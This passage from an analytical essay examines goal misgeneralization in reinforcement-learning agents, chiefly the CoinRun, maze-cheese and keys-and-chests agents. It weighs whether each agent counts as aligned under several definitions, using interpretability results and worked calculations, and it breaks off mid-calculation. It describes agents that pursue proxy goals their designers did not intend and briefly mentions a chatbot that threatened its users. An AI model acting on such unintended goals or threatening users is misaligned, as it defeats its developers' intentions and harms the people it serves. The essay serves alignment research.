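The test that Langosco and colleagues use to define goal misgeneralization makes the interpretive standard precise. It compares two probabilities for an agent's path, τ, one for something pursuing a goal and one for a device:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

In the first line, R is a candidate goal, written as a reward function. p(τ | R) is the probability that something pursuing R would take the path τ, and η(R) is the weight given to R before seeing the path. Multiplying these two and summing over all candidate goals gives the "agent mixture". The second line is the same sum for devices, where each d is a fixed rule for responding to what is nearby.

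The researchers calculated both mixtures for a maze on a 20-by-20 grid. Each candidate goal was to reach a particular accessible square, and all these goals had equal weight. They assumed that something pursuing a goal takes the best step except when it moves at random, and they averaged over every possible proportion of random steps. A device detects only whether the square in front of it is empty, a wall, the start or the goal, and it also sometimes moves at random.

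The results below are negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a smaller number means a better fit.

| Type of path | How the researchers constructed it | Agent mixture | Device mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | Shortest route to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest route to the usual place, though the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| Capability failure | Random steps, unless they meet a memorized route | 72 | 69 |
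| Robust | Shortest route to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

For goal misgeneralization, the difference of 15.9 means the path is about eight million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. For capability failure, the device mixture fits better, but only by 3. Fifty steps chosen at random from four directions would score about 69.3, so the device mixture does roughly as well as treating the path as noise. Its better fit here doesn't mean that anyone has found the rule behind the behaviour.

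None of these paths came from the CoinRun agent or any other trained network. The researchers built the misgeneralizing path to match what they had seen their maze agents do, and the failing path to imitate a policy that had memorized one route. The table therefore doesn't give the probability that the CoinRun agent is pursuing a goal.

The test can distinguish purposeful movement from aimless movement, but it also can't distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief. In the grid maze, a direct route to the goal's old location counts as pursuit of that location. But an agent that wanted to reach the goal, and believed it was still in its old place, would take the same route and get the same score.

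### A wrong goal or a wrong belief?

The mouse in the corridor of five squares trained with the cheese in the corner, on square 1. The cheese is now on square 5, and the mouse runs two steps left. It would take the same steps under either of two readings. On the wrong-goal reading, the mouse wants to be in the corner and may know where the cheese is. On the wrong-belief reading, it wants the cheese and mistakenly thinks the cheese is in the corner.

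Testing the mouse on more levels may not reveal whether it wants the cheese or the corner. Placing the cheese away from the corner distinguishes these goals only if the mouse knows where the cheese is. A mouse that wants the cheese but always believes it is in the corner will behave the same as a mouse that wants the corner, wherever the cheese is and however long the corridor.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result of this kind. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's biases and errors. A planner and a reward function are compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes them compatible, because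 one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is. So even someone who knew what the mouse would do in every possible situation couldn't work out what it wanted from that alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that takes the largest immediate reward with a reward function that rewards the agent for whatever it does. Every sensible explanation also has a reversed version that is about equally simple. For example, a mouse that likes cheese and plans well behaves exactly like one that hates cheese and plans as badly as possible. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem, since it depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

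They study human preferences and conclude that observers must make assumptions about what people want or how they reason, which observation can't supply. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, for example that somebody who walks into a glass door didn't see it. It's less clear what to assume about a neural network. But the theorem covers only behaviour, and researchers can also examine a network's internals in a way they can't with a passer-by.

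The difference between a wrong belief and a wrong goal matters more under some definitions than others. Under Christiano's definition, read *de re*, the mouse with the wrong belief is aligned and the mouse with the wrong goal is not. Under the definition from Shah, Irpan and colleagues, both are misaligned if the cheese is in plain view, because the mouse with the wrong belief had the information it needed and got its false belief from training. If the corridor were dark, there would be a much stronger case that this mouse had made a mistake and was not misaligned.

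### What could tell the two apart?

One approach is to correct the supposed mistake by making the cheese more conspicuous or letting the mouse reach the empty corner. Once in the corner, the mouse should look elsewhere if it wanted the cheese and stay if it wanted the corner.

A negative result is hard to interpret, though, because an agent with fixed weights and no memory can't learn from finding the corner empty. It may stay there even if it "wants" the cheese. A defender of the wrong-belief reading can always say that the belief is too rigid to change. But a belief that no evidence could change is hard to distinguish from wanting to be in the corner, since its only effect is to send the mouse there.

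Another approach is to remove the proxy, for example by replacing the corridor with a ring that has no corners. If the mouse goes straight to the cheese, the cheese matters to it at least somewhat. If it wanders, it may have wanted only the corner, or the unfamiliar shape may have disrupted its ability to navigate.

The most direct approach is to look inside the network. If it accurately represents where the cheese is and the agent still goes to the corner, a mistaken belief about the cheese's location becomes a much less plausible explanation. This would be easiest to check in an agent like PlaNet, which has separate parts for predicting events and estimating reward. Ngo and colleagues point out that better predictions would probably reduce such an agent's capability failures but could worsen goal misgeneralization, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

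A single policy network isn't divided into beliefs and desires. Its weights might amount to "go left here", with nothing to determine whether the agent does so because of a belief about the cheese or a liking for the corner. Neither explanation would then be true, so the question of which is right would have no answer, rather than one that is hard to find. Even the parts that a network does have can disagree. Langosco and colleagues found that the acting and evaluating parts of the CoinRun agent favoured different proxies.

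### Inside a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of a close relative of the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues had trained this network, which has about 3.5 million weights, to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner.

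Mini and colleagues first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. They excluded mazes with the cheese in the area where it was placed during training. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the rest, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. They the raised accuracy to 82.4% using only three distances: from the corner to the cheese, and from the fork to the cheese both along the path and in a straight line. This removed more than a third of the errors but left much of the behaviour unexplained. The straight-line distance mattered even after controlling for the distance along the path, which suggests that the agent is drawn to cheese that looks close.

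They then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network produces 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each measuring 16 by 16. In 11 of these channels, high values appeared wherever the cheese was. To find out whether the agent used this information, the researchers replaced the values in those channels with values from a different maze. When the cheese was elsewhere in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the location of the cheese, though not entirely.

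Changing a single number out of 32,768 was often enough to redirect the agent. When the researchers put a high value at one point in one of these channels, the agent tended to go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the actual cheese was more effective than any of the edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it that the researchers didn't find.

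In another experiment, they measured how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze, and then subtracted that difference while the agent was running. The agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese. They made a similar adjustment for the corner, and adding it made the agent more likely to go there. The two adjustments also worked together. But adding the cheese adjustment didn't make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner adjustment didn't make it avoid the corner.

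Mini and colleagues interpret these edits as changing which goal the agent pursues, but many of them could equally well be changing what it believes. If the 11 channels record where the cheese is, then writing a new location into them makes the network register cheese that isn't there, and the agent goes after it with the same goal as before. They themselves found that subtracting the cheese adjustment often had much the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese.

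The experiments show that a representation of the cheese's location guides the agent, which meets the weaker version of the representational standard. They don't show that the network predicts outcomes or searches through plans. They are also evidence against the idea that the agent goes to the corner because it believes the cheese is there, since the channels track the cheese's location when it is elsewhere in the maze. But a later layer might lose or override that information, so the experiments don't completely rule out the false-belief explanation.

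The results may not carry over to CoinRun. The cheese had up to 25 possible positions in training, so the maze agent had some reason to learn where it was. The coin was always next to the wall, so an agent could do perfectly well without looking for it. Langosco and colleagues found that maze agents trained with the cheese spread over a larger area reached randomly placed cheese more often, which fits this explanation.

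More recently, Brown and Young inferred their agents' preferences from behaviour, without examining the networks' internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines both the behaviour and the internals of agents built on language models.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the maze agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. It could also be described as having a single, more complicated goal, such as "get the cheese if it's close, and otherwise go to the corner". The separate adjustments for cheese and corner favour the first description, though not decisively. On either description, the agent is trying to get the cheese in some mazes and not in others. Christiano's definition doesn't specify how often an agent has to be trying, so reaching a single verdict on this agent would require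 a range of mazes and a rule for weighting them, as it would under a dispositional definition.

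## Is the CoinRun agent aligned?

When the coin is moved, the CoinRun agent often runs past it. This behavior settles some of the verdicts, but others depend on why the agent does so, and in particular on whether the coin influences where it goes at all.

### The game and the test

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and a level ends when the agent dies, gets the coin or has taken 1,000 steps. The coin was at the far right in this original design and was not put there to mislead the agent.

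Langosco and colleagues kept this arrangement for training. Their agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Agents trained from different random initial weights behaved the same way when the coin moved.

### Does the agent respond to the coin at all?

An agent that runs to the right will touch some coins simply because they lie in its path, so the number of coins it collects doesn't show whether it responds to them. Testing that requires comparing the agent with a policy that can't see coins.

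Langosco and colleagues estimated how often such a coin-blind policy would miss the coin and run on to the end. Their agent did this somewhat less often, which suggests that the coin weakly attracts it. But a coin in an unfamiliar place might instead disrupt the agent and get it killed more often. That would also lower the rate, because an agent that dies before reaching the coin or the end doesn't count as having misgeneralized its goal.

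Shah and colleagues trained their own CoinRun agents and tested them on levels with moved coins, with the coin either visible or invisible. Average rewards were nearly identical across ten training runs, with 1,000 episodes per evaluation. This is the cleanest of the comparisons, because the same agents play both versions and only the coin's visibility differs. However, the average would also stay the same if the coin attracted the agent in some levels and got in its way in others. Shah and colleagues also used a different training algorithm from Langosco and colleagues and gave their agents a memory, which the original agent lacks.

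Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent for as long as Langosco and colleagues did and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. They compared it with a simple policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down, which got the coin 55.50% of the time.

With so many levels, a gap of 3.63 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Armstrong and colleagues think the gap plausibly comes from skill. The trained agent has learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, so it gets further and runs into more coins. Their simple policy has none of these skills, which makes it a poor substitute for the same agent with the coin hidden. They also note that their figures aren't comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

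The gap is small, but it matters. If the coin attracts the agent a little, "go right" does not fully describe what the agent pursues. The agent would be more like the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied, which went for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. If the coin has no effect, the agent's success in training did not depend on the coin being there.

The evidence suggests that the agent has almost no attraction to coins. The best-controlled comparison found almost none, and both of the small gaps can be explained without it. None of the comparisons rules out a weak attraction in some levels, but when Armstrong and colleagues watched their agent play, they saw it run past coins without seeking them out. In one level, with the coin in view behind it, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

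### The actor and the critic

The network that Langosco and colleagues trained has two outputs, an actor and a critic, which share the layers that process the image. The actor assigns a probability to each possible action, and these probabilities determine what the agent does next. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, counting later reward for less. In training, the algorithm compares the result of an action with the critic's prediction and makes the action more likely if the result was better than predicted. The critic therefore affects what the actor learns, but it is not used to choose actions at test.

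Because the coin is the only source of reward, the critic's estimate is in effect a forecast of whether, and how soon, the agent will get the coin. Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and compared the critic's estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference at any stage.

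Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Such maps are hard to interpret, and they allow that the coin may still affect the estimate somewhat.

A different CoinRun network gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. For *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained a network on the ordinary game for about two billion steps and found a pattern of internal activity that detects coins. At one point, the critic's estimate of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

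The shape happened to be next to a wall, as the coin always was in training, so the network may have learned to detect a coin beside a wall rather than coins in general. When researchers later put this network into levels with moved coins, it ran past them too. So a network can contain something that detects coins, at least in their usual place, and still not go for them when they are elsewhere.

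### Getting the coin, going to the wall and going right

In an ordinary level, an agent that goes for the coin, one that heads for the end wall and one that simply goes right all end up in the same place. Moving the coin distinguishes the first agent from the other two, but it can't distinguish those two from each other, because the wall stops them both.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and continued to the right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. If the actor's choices had followed the critic's estimates, the agent would have stayed there or come back.

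| Candidate goal | What an agent with this goal would do when the coin has moved | What it would do at a permeable end wall | Which output it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Go to the coin, turning back if necessary | Look for the coin, wherever it is | Neither |
| Go to the wall | Run to the end of the level | Stop at the wall or return to it | Critic |
| Go right | Run to the end of the level | Pass through and keep going | Actor |

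*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about which goals agents tend to learn, lists other candidate goals that would have worked in training. One is "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", but the missed coins count against it. The post also says that "always travel to the right" might lead to different behaviour from "go to the end of the level" if the agent didn't start at the left edge or the level didn't end on the right.

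A level with the start on the right and the end on the left would distinguish those two goals. To measure whether the agent prefers the coin or the end, one could start it halfway along a level, with a visible coin on its left and the end wall equally far to its right. This would be the closest CoinRun equivalent of the two-object mazes that Brown and Young used. In either test, the unfamiliar start might confuse the agent. Aimless behaviour would then be a capability failure and no evidence about its goal.

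### What the agent does

Under behaviour alignment, the agent is aligned in levels where the coin is at the end and misaligned in levels where it runs past a coin it could have reached. Hitting a moved coin by accident counts as a success, because an output-based verdict doesn't depend on why the agent produced the output.

The verdicts under impact alignment and intent alignment depend on whether missing an available coin counts as bad. If it doesn't, the agent passes both tests in every level, because even a flawless policy of going right would do nothing worse than miss coins. If it does, the agent fails both tests when the levels considered include ones where the coin has been moved.

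Task reliability, as Jha and colleagues define it, comes in degrees, so it needs a number. Suppose that the coin has moved in a share β of the levels the agent meets, and that the agent always succeeds in the rest. With the success rate that Armstrong and colleagues measured, about 59% for moved coins, the overall success rate is:

(1 − β) + 0.59β = 1 − 0.41β

The agent gets the coin in 99.6% of levels if β is 1%, in 95.9% if β is 10%, and in 59% if every coin has moved. Someone who judged the agent by its results where coins rarely move would find it almost perfectly aligned.

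The assumption that the agent never fails elsewhere is slightly generous. The network that Hilton and colleagues studied failed in about one ordinary level in 200, after training for ten times as long. If the agent failed at the same rate, then over 10,000 levels with β at 1%, it would fail in about 50 of the 9,900 ordinary levels and about 41 of the 100 levels with moved coins. Overall success would be 99.1%, and more than half of the failures would be in ordinary levels.

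Jha and colleagues separate harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by competence directed at the wrong thing. The 50 accidents roughly fit the first category and the 41 missed coins the second, a difference that a measure of task reliability doesn't distinguish. The two kinds of failure need different remedies, because more practice on ordinary levels might prevent the accidents but would give the agent no reason to stop running past coins.

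Some of the 41 are probably accidents as well. The 59% figure doesn't distinguish coins the agent ran past from coins it never reached because it died or got stuck. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues describe, their agent stayed on the left, near some monsters, though it could have reached the coin by jumping. Abdel Sadek and colleagues addressed this problem in their own games by also scoring agents on the proxy goal. If an agent does badly on the intended goal but well on the proxy, incompetence is unlikely to be the main cause.

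### What the agent would do

Under a dispositional definition, the agent is aligned over the training levels and misaligned over levels with randomly placed coins. Over a mixture of the two, the verdict depends on how much failure the definition tolerates. If the agent may fall short of perfect success by up to five percentage points, then 0.41β can be at most 0.05, so the agent counts as aligned as long as no more than about 12% of the coins have moved.

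The 59% figure is also an average over random positions. An adversary choosing the levels could put every coin where an agent running right would never touch it, such as on a ledge away from the main route, and the success rate would fall towards zero. The agent therefore fails when judged by its worst results if the range of levels includes moved coins, however rare.

A dispositional definition can also distinguish the agent from others that would score about the same on ordinary levels.

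Langosco and colleagues produced such agents by moving the coin in some of the training levels. Placing it randomly in just 2% of them greatly reduced goal misgeneralization in the test, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. Even the simple policy of Armstrong and colleagues got more than half of the randomly placed coins. With 2% of coins moved, an agent that went right would therefore have missed the coin in fewer than one training level in 100.

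Shah and colleagues moved the coin more often but not as far. When they placed it at random within the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to get coins anywhere in the level. The possible positions were 10% of the level's length apart, so roughly two thirds of the coins were away from the very end.

The agents with more varied training and the original agent are about equally aligned under an output-based definition applied to levels with the coin at the end. The agents with more varied training are better aligned under a dispositional definition applied to levels where the coin has been moved. This difference matters to anyone choosing an agent for an unfamiliar setting, and it wouldn't show up in scores from ordinary levels.

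### Could the agent have gone for the coin?

The capability-relative test counts an agent as misaligned only if it could have done what its designers wanted and could tell when they wanted it. When the CoinRun agent runs past a coin, its designers would clearly have preferred something else, but it is harder to establish that the agent meets these two conditions.

The agents trained with some moved coins show that networks of this kind can learn to get them. But those agents have different weights, so their success doesn't establish what the original agent can do. The test is whether a little extra training would be enough for the original agent to get moved coins too.

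Armstrong and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They built a second agent using the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). After ordinary training, this agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, mostly by moving right, and recorded what it saw without receiving any reward. The algorithm compared these images with images from training and produced two candidate reward rules, one for getting to the right and one for getting the coin. A person can choose between the rules by comparing an example image for each.

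With the coin rule selected, the ACE agent trained for another 100,000 steps using its own estimate of the reward, and then got the coin in 71.70% of levels. It turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. Another version, which had no help choosing between the rules and pursued an average of both, got the coin in 65.42% of levels.

Those 100,000 steps are only 0.05% of the original 200 million, which suggests that going back for a coin isn't far beyond what the standard agent can do. But the ACE agent missed more than a quarter of the coins. It also used a proprietary algorithm that worked from pairs of successive images, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a little extra training on the original network.

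It also doesn't show that the original agent can tell levels with the coin at the end from levels with the coin elsewhere. To do that, the agent has to register where the coin is. The critic's insensitivity to the coin and the nearly identical rewards with the coin invisible give no sign that it does. But they don't rule it out, because a network may register something that has no effect on its outputs. One could check by training a probe to detect the coin's position, or by briefly training the original agent further on levels with moved coins.

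The verdict under the capability-relative test is therefore "undetermined". For the same reason, it is uncertain whether the failure should be called goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues apply that term only if the agent is capable of the intended goal in the new setting, and they accept CoinRun as an example. The results with more varied training make it plausible that the original agent had this capability, but there is less direct evidence about that agent than the fame of the case suggests.

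### Is the agent trying to get the coin?

On the *de re* reading of Christiano's definition, which suits these games, the CoinRun agent is aligned only if it is trying to get the coin. Whether it is trying to do that depends on the standard for having a goal.

The verdict is most definite under the interpretive standard. In its training levels, the agent has the goals of both getting the coin and going right, like the mouse while the cheese was in the corner, so it is aligned there. In levels where the coin has been moved, only going right fits the agent's behavior, and getting past enemies and pits to the far end is hard enough to count as a goal, so the agent is misaligned in those levels.

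Networks that play CoinRun can meet the representational standard for some objects. Hilton and colleagues edited their network's weights to make it blind to buzzsaws, one of the game's obstacles. Over 10,000 levels, deaths from buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while deaths from other causes hardly changed. So the network's representation of buzzsaws had helped it avoid them.

By contrast, the evidence suggests that no representation of the coin was guiding the agents that Shah and colleagues trained. If one had been, hiding the coin should have made them do noticeably worse, but it didn't. So the CoinRun agent is probably not trying to get the coin in this sense, which means it isn't aligned.

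It doesn't follow that the agent has a different goal. An agent can go right without representing a destination, by favouring "right" whatever the image shows and jumping when something is in the way. The end wall would be the most natural destination, but the agent runs straight through it when it can. If the network represents no goal, neither "aligned" nor "misaligned" applies, at least under a definition about what the agent is trying to do. Whether the agent has an unintended goal is therefore undetermined under the representational standard.

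Under the search standard, the whole verdict is undetermined, because none of the CoinRun experiments looked for a search process inside the network.

All of this leaves out the wrong-belief reading, on which the agent wants the coin but believes it is at the end of the level, as it was throughout training. On this reading, Christiano's definition would count the agent as aligned.

The main evidence against the CoinRun agent being aligned is that it doesn't turn back when it finds no coin at the end of the level. This shows very little, because the agent Langosco and colleagues trained has no memory and so can't remember a coin it passed earlier.

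But lack of memory doesn't explain everything. In the level where the agent of Armstrong and colleagues kept jumping against the wall, the coin was in the same image as the wall, so no memory was needed to see that the coin was behind it. The agents that Shah and colleagues trained had a memory and still typically ignored moved coins. A defender of the wrong-belief reading can reply that these agents had never been in a level where the coin wasn't at the end, so training gave them no reason to learn to search.

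The agent's behavior at the permeable wall is harder to explain as a mistaken belief about where the coin is. An agent that expected to find a coin beside the wall should have stopped there, but this one kept going every time. A belief that the coin was always further to the right could explain this but, like the mouse's unshakeable belief about the corner, it would be hard to distinguish from a tendency to go there regardless of the coin.

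The wrong-belief reading fits the critic much better. The critic forecasts reward, and a high forecast beside a wall with no coin is wrong. Langosco and colleagues describe the critic as having learned a proxy goal, but one could just as well say it has learned a false generalization about where reward comes from. However, the critic plays no part in choosing actions at test, so its mistake can't explain why the agent goes past the coin.

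For the actor, the wrong-belief reading has little support, although behaviour alone could never refute it. The best-supported verdict under Christiano's definition is that the agent isn't trying to get the coin. Under the definition from Shah, Irpan and colleagues, the behaviour is misaligned whether the agent's tendency to go right is a goal, a belief or neither. Training gave the agent that tendency, and the designers wouldn't endorse it as a reason for running past a coin in plain view.

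### A prominent description of the case

The government-commissioned *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a model as misaligned when it "acquires goals that conflict with the intentions of its developers". It uses the CoinRun agent as its example of how goal misgeneralization can lead to this. According to the report, when the coin had moved, the agent ignored it and "navigated to its original location instead".

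That accurately describes where the agent ended up in ordinary test levels, but it is probably wrong about the agent's goal. When the wall was permeable, the agent reached the coin's original location and kept going. The critic assigned high value to that location, but it didn't control the agent's actions. The description "kept running right" would have fitted both experiments.

The larger claim, that the agent acquired a goal, holds under the interpretive standard, but nobody has shown that it holds under the representational or search standards. Bengio and colleagues introduce goal misgeneralization as a case in which a model draws "incorrect general lessons from its training data", and an incorrect lesson sounds more like a false belief than a conflicting goal. The distinction may not matter much in a short explanation for policymakers, since the agent misses the coin either way. It matters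 more if readers take the example as evidence that trained systems contain goals of their own, which the CoinRun experiments weren't designed to establish.

In the same chapter, Bengio and colleagues call a chatbot that threatened its users misaligned "in the sense that it produced outputs no one intended". In this output-based sense, the CoinRun agent was aligned during training. Under the goal-based definition, it would already have been misaligned during training if it had acquired a conflicting goal by then.

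## Is the keys-and-chests agent aligned?

The keys-and-chests agent needs keys to open chests, and it does open some, so it does at least part of what its designers wanted. Its failure is a matter of degree, whereas the CoinRun agent either gets the coin or doesn't. Several of the verdicts therefore depend on how far the keys-and-chests agent falls short. Others depend on whether it wants keys for themselves or only to open chests.

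### What the agent did

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the game from Heist, a maze game in the same collection as the version of CoinRun they used. Opening a chest uses up one key. The training levels had two chests for every key, and the test levels reversed that ratio.

When keys were plentiful, the agent still collected them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it chased the keys shown in its inventory display until the episode ended, leaving one or more chests closed.

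Koch and colleagues don't say how often this happened, how many chests stayed closed or how long the detours were. Langosco and colleagues do report that the agent's reward in levels with many keys was "much lower" than in training. How severe a failure this was depends on the numbers of keys and chests, but they give only the proportions.

An agent can open only as many chests as there are keys or chests, whichever is fewer. Suppose the training levels had 6 keys and 12 chests, and the test levels had 6 keys and 3 chests. A perfect agent would open 6 chests in training and 3 at test, so its reward would halve without any mistake. If the test levels instead had 12 keys and 6 chests, a perfect agent could open 6 in both, so a much lower reward at test would mean that the trained agent was leaving many chests closed.

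### Wanting the means

An agent pursues an instrumental goal for the sake of something else and a final goal for its own sake. Someone buying groceries needs bags to carry them home, so it makes sense to pick up bags until there are enough. A shopper who keeps picking up bags after that either wants bags for their own sake or has misjudged how many they need.

Koch and colleagues classify keys and chests as a failure involving an instrumental goal. They compare it with the human appetite for high-calorie food, which served people well in the environment where it evolved but now often leads to obesity. In CoinRun, by contrast, they think the agent replaced the goal of getting the coin with a simple rule about which way to move. Going right doesn't help the agent get a coin on its left, but a key helps it open a chest wherever the chest is, unless it already has enough keys.

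Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a game where an agent collects apples and avoids monsters. The agent can also pick up shields. When a monster runs into a shielded agent, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. In long episodes the monsters run out, which makes further shields useless. In these episodes, an agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. But it didn't ignore apples, and Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced levels without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

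The possible goals in keys and chests also form a spectrum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who built their own version of the game, suggest writing the proxy goal as a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. The closer η is to 1, the closer the proxy is to the intended goal.

Even a slight liking for keys could produce a lot of hoarding. Suppose η is 0.9, so a chest is worth nine times as much as a key. The agent has a key and is standing beside the last chest, and opening it will end the episode. There is one more key in the maze, 50 steps away. With the discount of 0.999 per step that both groups used in training, the agent's options are worth:

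- Open the chest now: 0.9
- Fetch the key, come back and open the chest: 0.1 × 0.999⁵⁰ + 0.9 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.909

An agent that pursued this goal perfectly would, if there was time, make a 100-step detour for a key it couldn't use. Koch and colleagues infer from the hoarding that their agent values collecting keys more than opening chests. This doesn't follow, because an agent that valued chests far more could still collect every key, as the example shows.

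### How much does hoarding cost?

The cost to the intended goal depends on what one measures. Suppose a test level has three chests, and the best possible play opens them after 40, 60 and 80 steps. (These distances are invented.) With each chest worth 1 and the same discount, the total return is:

0.999⁴⁰ + 0.999⁶⁰ + 0.999⁸⁰ ≈ 2.83

An agent that opens the first two chests on time, then collects all the spare keys and opens the last chest after 150 steps scores 2.76, a loss of about 2%. If, after the first two chests, it instead spends the rest of the episode chasing its inventory and never opens the last one, it scores 1.90, a loss of about a third.

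| What the agent does | Chests opened | Discounted return | Steps before the last chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight for the chests | 3 of 3 | 2.83 | 80 |
| Collects all the keys, then opens the last chest | 3 of 3 | 2.76 | 150 |
| Chases its inventory | 2 of 3 | 1.90 | Never opens it |

Under task reliability, the agent that collects all the keys is therefore perfect if we count chests opened, 2% short if we use discounted return, and very inefficient if we count steps, since it takes nearly twice as long as it should. None of these measures is obviously the right one. The intended goal was to open chests, with no stated requirement to do so quickly. The discount is a setting of the training algorithm, so it's debatable whether it's part of what the designers wanted. If it isn't, an agent that hoards keys but eventually opens every chest fully achieves the intended goal.

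Counting wasted effort is difficult because some detours for extra keys are worthwhile. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that picking up several keys at once may delay the next chest slightly but get the agent to later ones sooner. A detour is wasteful only if the agent already has enough keys for the remaining chests, or if it takes more time than it saves.

Under behaviour alignment, inventory-chasing is misaligned on any of these measures, because the designers wanted the agent to open chests and it spends the rest of the episode not doing so. If the agent opens the last chest late, the verdict depends on whether the designers cared about the delay. The same is true under impact alignment. Under intent alignment, a flawless policy that valued both keys and chests would open every chest if it had time, so the agent passes if the episodes are long enough and lateness isn't bad.

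A time limit can turn a small loss into a large one. In the version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, an episode lasts at most 128 steps. An agent that left its last chest until step 150 would run out of time, so the loss from the detour would rise from 2% in the example to a third.

### The 2025 version of the experiment

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests as their ordinary levels, and mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests as their distinguishing levels, where hoarding keys usually leads to a worse result. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level, so a perfect agent's reward doesn't fall simply because there are fewer chests. This removes the main ambiguity in the original comparison.

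The classification is approximate. If all the surplus keys are on the shortest route between the chests, collecting them takes no extra steps and the level doesn't distinguish the goals. Walls can also make some keys or chests unreachable, so even a perfect agent can't always open three chests. The performance of agents trained entirely on levels with many keys is a better benchmark than opening three chests.

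Agents trained in the standard way misgeneralized when fewer than about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. They did well in ordinary levels but got low returns in levels with many keys. Delay alone can't explain the low returns, because in this version of the game a chest opened on the last step is still worth 0.88. An agent that opened three chests would get at least 2.64, so a much lower return in a level where all three chests are reachable means that the agent left chests closed.

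To check that these agents weren't incompetent, the researchers measured how many keys they carried on average. No level of this kind has more than three chests, so carrying more than three keys is a sign of hoarding. Across the training mixtures, the results for keys mirrored those for reward, which suggests that agents did badly because they were collecting keys and not because they were lost.

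It's less clear why as many as 10% of the levels had to be distinguishing. The small loss of reward from hoarding probably isn't the whole explanation. If hoarding lowers the reward by only 2% in a distinguishing level, and a tenth of the training levels are distinguishing, an agent that hoards loses just 0.2% of its reward in training, so training does little to correct the hoarding. But the maze with the cheese in the corner needed about the same share of distinguishing levels, and a mouse that goes to the wrong place there gets no reward at all.

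The researchers also tried training in which an adversary looks for levels where the agent's return falls far short of the best possible. One method estimated the best possible return as the highest the agent had ever achieved in that level. In keys and chests, this method worked worse than ordinary training when paired with the most flexible adversary. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom does well there by chance. The estimate is therefore too low, and a poor return looks close to the best possible.

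The other method calculated the true maximum. With 10 keys and 3 chests, there are 720 ways to choose three keys in order, 6 orders for the chests, and 5 ways to interleave them so that the agent always has a key when it reaches a chest. That makes 21,600 sequences, few enough for a computer to check them all. With this method, the most flexible adversary largely prevented misgeneralization at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

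These results matter for the output-based verdict as well as for training, because a hoarding agent could seem nearly perfect if judged by its own best performance. To measure task reliability, we have to compare the agent with the best possible play, which is much harder to work out here than in CoinRun, where success just means getting the coin.

### What the agent would do in other levels

Under a dispositional definition, the original agent is aligned on its training levels, assuming it plays them about as well as possible. On levels with many keys, the verdict depends on how often the agent leaves chests closed.

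Suppose the definition allows an average shortfall of 5% in discounted return. In the example, opening the last chest late costs 2.2%, and never opening it costs 32.7%. If the agent chases its inventory in a share q of these levels and opens the last chest late in the rest, its average shortfall is:

2.2(1 − q) + 32.7q = 2.2 + 30.5q (in percent)

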